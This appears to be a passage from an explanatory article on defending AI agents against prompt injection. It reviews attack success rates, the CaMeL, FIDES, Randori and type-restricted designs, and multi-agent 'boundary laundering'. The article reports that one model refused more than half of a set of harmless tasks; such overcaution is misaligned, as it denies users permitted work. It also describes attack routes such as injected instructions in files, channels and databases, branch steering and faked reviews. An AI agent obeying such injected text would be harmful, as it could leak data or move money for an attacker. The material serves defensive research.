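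Anthropic's models have improved too. In coding tests with adaptive attacks and 200 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to the consultancy Digital Applied's June summary of the system card (2026). Anthropic also reported that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company.

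The same model can have very different attack success rates in different settings. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts when the agent worked in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Neither setting is a chat channel, so a company can't assume that either figure applies to its Slack agent.

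These results also predate the newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and that same month OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models will probably resist the older attacks better, but a company that switches to one should still test it with its own tools and the kinds of messages its agent receives.

### What 1% means after a hundred attempts

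A low attack success rate gives less protection when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the formula used for Freysa's 482 messages gives the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 299 attempts, the chance exceeds 95%. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%. A program may need only minutes to send 1,000 messages if the chat platform doesn't limit how fast it can send them.

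Real attempts are not independent, however, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. This makes repetition less effective than the formula predicts. In an extreme case, an agent might always fail on one task in a hundred and never on the other 99. Its average failure rate would be 1%, but an attacker who picked a task at random and tried it a hundred times would still have only a 1% chance of success. Repeating the same text may also achieve little if the model runs at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers, as the models did in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*.

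But an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. The 63% could therefore be too low for a skilled attacker and too high for someone who keeps sending the same message.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were far from what the formula predicts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen from 17.8% after one attempt to 79% after eight and almost 100% long before the 200th. According to VentureBeat, the actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Attacks evidently succeeded early in some scenarios, while in about a fifth they never succeeded. With additional safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts fell to 57.1%, which would still be unacceptable if one success could empty a bank account.

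The attacks on GPT-5 followed a similar pattern. Hofer and colleagues made four separate runs for each combination of user task and attacker's goal, and tried each resulting attack six times. At least one of the 24 tries succeeded in 30% of the combinations, compared with the roughly 69% expected if every try had had the same independent 4.7% chance. A company could use results like these to find the tasks that fail repeatedly, and then remove a tool or add a check for those tasks.

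Companies can also limit the number of attempts, for instance by suspending an account after several blocked tool calls. This helps most when attackers have to experiment on the live agent, and less when they can practise on a copy or when the agent is a public product that anyone can install.

How low the attack success rate has to be depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who tries 100 times will succeed once on average. That one success might only make the support bot open an unnecessary ticket, but Freysa would lose its whole prize pool.

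## CaMeL and restricted data types

In AgentDojo, switching off unneeded tools gave little protection when the user's task needed the same tools as the attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which tries to protect such tasks by fixing the tool calls in advance and recording where each value in them came from. A related approach lets untrusted text supply only a number, a true-or-false value or one item from a list.

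### A program written in advance

CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM design, in which a privileged model plans and a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. It never sees what the tools return. When the program needs something from an email or a channel message, it calls the quarantined model, which extracts a value in a set format, such as an email address.

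An interpreter then runs the program line by line. It attaches tags called capabilities to each value, recording the value's source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is also untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies, which are rules written in ordinary code. An email policy might allow messages to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

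The tags add a check that the dual-LLM design lacked for cases where an untrusted document determines who receives an email. Willison, who proposed that design, writes that he had not noticed the flaw until he read the CaMeL paper. He also likes that CaMeL doesn't rely on another model to detect attacks, because if a detector catches 99% of them, an attacker can still look for the 1% it misses.

### A Slack request, line by line

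Suppose an employee asks a Slack agent to find out from the #events channel which room Thursday's meeting is in, and to send the answer to Dora. The privileged model might write this program:

```
messages = read_channel("events")
room = ask_quarantined_model("Which room is Thursday's meeting in?", messages)
send_direct_message(recipient="Dora", body=room)
```

Anyone in #events could have posted a malicious message. Such a message would reach the quarantined model in the second line, but by then the program is complete. The message can't add a fourth line, send an email or open another channel. It can't redirect the answer either, because the name "Dora" came from the employee's request.

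A prompt injection can still change the value of `room`. The quarantined model might return the wrong room or a phishing link, which Dora would then receive from a colleague's agent. The interpreter records that the value came from untrusted text, so a policy could block the message, but it would also block the correct room, which comes from the same channel. A narrower policy could reject any text that contains a link. The program could also make the quarantined model choose from the company's list of rooms, which would rule out a link but not the wrong room.

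The tags also protect privacy. If #events is a private channel and Dora is not a member, a policy can stop the agent from sending her anything derived from the channel, even a single word.

The request becomes riskier if the employee asks the agent to send the answer to whoever is organising the meeting, because the recipient then also comes from the channel and an attacker could pose as the organiser. Under a policy that accepts only trusted recipients, the interpreter would stop and ask the employee.

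This assumes that the privileged model reads only text from someone allowed to instruct the agent. In Slack, other software would have to check the sender's user ID and keep the rest of the thread out of the model's input. The agent would then struggle with a request like "do what Alice suggested above", because the privileged model would have to write the program without reading Alice's suggestion.

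### Choosing between branches

A program can include conditions. For example, the employee might ask the agent to book a larger room if more than ten people say they are coming. Whether the agent books the room then depends on the messages in #events, so an attacker could trigger the booking by faking replies. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and reports that it remains possible against agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, even with additional defences.

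A CaMeL program therefore works like a list of permitted actions that the privileged model writes for a single request. The most harm an attacker can do depends on the worst path through the program, with the worst values the policies allow. A short program usually leaves an attacker little choice, but a very general one may let the attacker choose almost anything.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an extreme case from a test of CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated bank. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had to write its program without access to the file's contents, so it included a branch for each tool. Whoever controlled the file could then choose among the tools. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies switched off.

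### What the policies cost

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the bank's 16 tasks three times each, with two models, and compared the results with policies on and off. The number of attacks varies because some runs did not finish.

| CaMeL in the simulated bank | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
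| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Only five of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off. Turning the policies on stopped those five too but nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed.

The policies are probably more useful than these figures suggest. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would not normally contain. In the other 47, the program might contain every tool call the attack needed. AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to give the agent new instructions, which CaMeL's design prevents. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would be more likely to supply a false value, and without policies CaMeL would not stop that value from reaching a tool.

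CaMeL completed even fewer tasks in the simulated Slack workspace. Garby and colleagues cite a comparison from Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, in which CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks. Zhou and colleagues' own system completed 8 with policies and 15 without. In their system, the model writes programs in Haskell, which lets software check a program against the policies before running it. For example, a research assistant can add an entry to a bibliography only if the entry came from a trusted database, because no other value has the required type. Unlike a CaMeL agent, an agent in this system can look at a result and then write another program under the same rules.

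That flexibility did not help much in Slack. Zhou and colleagues observe that many of the tasks involve flows of information "that no secure policy would admit". In one AgentDojo task, for example, the agent has to invite Dora using the email address on her website, which it can't do under a policy that forbids invitations to addresses from websites.

One option is to ask the user. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that this has limits and write that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of confirmations and approve everything. Willison, who shares this concern, has worked in application security for two decades and still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system. In a company, having an administrator write the policies once would be more realistic than expecting each employee to do it.

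Garby and colleagues took another approach with an agent called Randori. Its privileged model can approve particular uses of untrusted data while writing the program, before it has seen anything an attacker could have written. Randori also tests the program on simulated data before running it on real data. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 tasks, and across three models it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

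In both successful attacks, a user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without the advance approvals, Randori blocked this attack, but it also couldn't make the payment from a genuine file. CaMeL's developers had a similar case in their own tests and considered it outside the threats CaMeL was meant to stop. A tag can show that a payment request came from a file, but not that the company owes the money.

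### Gaps in the tracking

The protection also depends on CaMeL's interpreter attaching the right tags, and Garby and colleagues found that it sometimes fails to. The interpreter tags a variable when a line of the program changes it. If a secret value makes the program skip that line, the variable gets no new tag, even though its unchanged value now reveals something about the secret. The interpreter also treats text as trusted after the program has inserted an untrusted value into it.

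The second fault may matter more for a chat agent, because programs that compose messages insert values into text all the time. An attacker can't rewrite the program to exploit either fault, but the privileged model might write a vulnerable program by accident.

CaMeL's developers have not proved that their tracking is sound, and they call such work a "crucial direction". Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved that secret values in it can't influence public output, apart from what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes. They checked the proof with the software Lean. Developers who use the language still have to label their data sources correctly and put checks on the tools that need them.

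### FIDES decides one step at a time

CaMeL's program has to allow for whatever the tools might return. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that planning everything first is less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent has to revise its approach in response to feedback. Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose each tool call after seeing some of the earlier results (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

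FIDES labels each piece of data to show whether it is trusted and who may read it. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then anything the agent derives from both *x* and *y* has the readers

*R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can read a private channel, and Bob, Carol and Dan can read an email. Then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A policy can allow the agent to post the summary only in a channel whose members are all allowed to read it. A rule like this would have prevented the leaks of Gmail and Zoom data in Beede's tests if the software had labelled the data correctly.

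FIDES shows the model trusted results directly and puts untrusted ones into variables that the model can pass to a tool without reading. If the model opens one of these variables, FIDES treats the model's later decisions as untrusted and can block any tool call that could have serious consequences.

The privileged model can also use the answer to a narrow question about a variable. For example, a user might ask the agent to read their latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A quarantined model reads the emails and returns only true or false. If the result is true, it extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the privileged model passes to the calendar tool without reading. A malicious email could make the agent create a false event with details the attacker chose, but it could not give the privileged model any other instruction.

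Costa and colleagues propose policies based on how much information an answer can carry. A Boolean carries at most one bit and a choice from *n* items at most log₂ *n* bits, while free text has no fixed limit. A policy could therefore let a Boolean from an untrusted email influence an important action but prevent free text from doing so.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, leaving out these narrow answers because most tasks did not need them. The table gives the results for the Slack workspace. The last column uses AgentDojo's own count of successful attacks.

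| Agent in the simulated Slack workspace | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 93.3% | 60 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 20.0% | 7 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.8% | 13 |
| FIDES with policies | 47.6% | 3 |

The ordinary agent could do little under the policies, because reading one untrusted message made everything after it untrusted. FIDES completed more than twice as many tasks under the same policies, but only about half as many as an unprotected agent. One reason is that the next tool call depends on what the agent has just read in 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% in the office suite. Averaged over all four settings, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies rose from 8% with GPT-4o to 16% with OpenAI's o1, a better model.

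Costa and colleagues inspected the successful attacks by hand and concluded that none of those that occurred with the policies in force was a real success. In some cases the software had blocked the tool call, but the benchmark still counted the attack as successful. In others the policies allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message that contained no link and disclosed nothing confidential. Such a message could still mislead a colleague, so zero successes does not mean that untrusted text had no harmful influence.

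### Answers too narrow for an instruction

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested a design in which the quarantined model can give the privileged model only whole numbers, decimal numbers, Booleans and items from a fixed list. None of these can express a new instruction, provided the developer has checked the list.

The number of answers also matters. A series of *k* choices from a list of *n* items has *n*ᵏ possible values. Three Booleans allow only eight combinations, but a hundred choices from a list of 26 could spell out a sentence. Jacob and colleagues therefore limit the length of such a series. A single number without an upper limit could also encode text, so it is safer to give numbers a range.

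They built three agents and compared each with an ordinary version. The first shopped online, where a product review might contain injected text. The quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and on its relevance. The privileged model saw the median scores and the number of reviews, but not the reviews.

The second agent arranged meetings by email. It received the other person's suggested times as items from a fixed list of slots, so an instruction in the email to disclose the user's calendar could not reach it.

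The third agent fixed software bugs. From each bug report, the quarantined model extracted a category and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. Another model used these to write three plans without seeing the report. A judge that had read the report picked the best plan, but it could return only the plan's number.

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, restricted | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, restricted |
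|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not reduce the first two agents' performance, probably because they needed only a score or a time from the text. The bug-fixing agent fixed about a third fewer bugs, since a report often contains an explanation that can't be expressed as categories and line numbers. Its format also took considerable testing to develop.

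Each agent faced only one wording of the attack, but the format itself keeps the instruction out, so a more persuasive wording shouldn't make much difference.

### A wrong answer in the right format

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow answer can still be false. Their definition of prompt injection excludes attempts to mislead an agent with false information, so the 0% success rates don't cover such attempts.

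In the shopping test, the attacker wanted to stop the agent from buying a particular product. An attacker could try to do the same to the restricted agent by posting bad reviews. Taking the median score protects against false reviews only while they are a minority. Suppose five genuine reviews get support scores of 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10. The median is 9, and it stays at 9 if one false review replaces the 10 with a 0. If three of the five are false and score 0, the median falls to 0.

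The number of bits in an answer is also a poor measure of the harm it can do. Freysa's decision to approve or refuse a payout was a single bit, and it was worth more than $47,000. An account-recovery assistant could ask a quarantined model whether the person in the chat owns the account. The answer could not contain an instruction, but a convincing liar might still get a "true". Letting a Boolean from untrusted text trigger an important action is safe only if the consequences of a wrong answer are tolerable. That usually permits creating a calendar event but rules out resetting a password, since a wrong answer could give a stranger access to the account.

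Free text can also bypass the narrow answers. The scheduling agent copies the other person's description of the meeting into the user's calendar through a variable it never reads. This protects the agent, but the user will see the description, and another agent may later read it in the calendar.

### Teams of CaMeL agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that each run CaMeL stay safe when they delegate tasks to one another. In the systems it studied, a parent agent calls a child agent as if it were a tool, and the child treats the parent's message as a user request.

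In the paper's main example, a user asks for all job applicants' information to be summarised and sent to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the information from a database agent, summarises it and passes the summary to a notification agent to send. An attacker has put an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinator both follow their original programs, because their privileged models never see the data. But the coordinator puts the summary into the text of its request to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model reads the attacker's instruction as part of the request and writes a program that sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, since the text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. Bankrbot made a similar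 mistake when it treated text as Grok's own command, although a stranger had got Grok to write it.

Tags alone might not have stopped the email, because the notification agent's program contained the outside address as if a user had supplied it. A policy that checked only where the address came from would have allowed the email, but a list of approved recipients would have blocked it.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The child's privileged model sees the instruction but not the contents of the variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. The variables keep their tags when they pass to the child. In the job applicant example, the coordinator would tell the notification agent to send the contents of a variable to Julie, and the attacker's text would stay inside the variable.

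To measure the effect, they divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents. In the Slack workspace, for instance, one agent handled Slack and another handled the web. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each configuration, without security policies. The table shows the results with no CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL. The figures for completed tasks come from runs without attacks.

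| Model | Attack success: none / separate / multi | Tasks completed: none / separate / multi |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0% / 0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0% / 0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

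The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. In one, a user asked for feedback on Dora's and Eve's websites, and text on a site made the Slack agent send Alice a malicious link.

The older models gained the most protection, but they also lost more than half of their completed tasks. GPT-5.5's task completion rate fell by about 21 percentage points with multi-CaMeL, with no measurable gain in protection, because none of the attacks had worked on it without CaMeL. An adaptive attacker might do better. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test, and these refusals make its figures look worse than they should. On the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either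 version.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the program had not allowed for something a tool returned. In a second benchmark, on industrial equipment maintenance, a child agent sometimes couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates the parent had requested, so it returned data for similar ones. The parent was running a program it had written in advance and did not detect the substitution, so wrong values passed between agents even without an attacker.

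Multi-CaMeL also inherits the gaps in CaMeL's tracking, and Peters-Gill and colleagues have shown only that it works when each agent has a single parent. They leave to future work agents that communicate as equals or through shared storage. Agents in a Slack channel often do both. When one posts a message, the others receive it as untagged text, so their software has to determine again whether to trust it.
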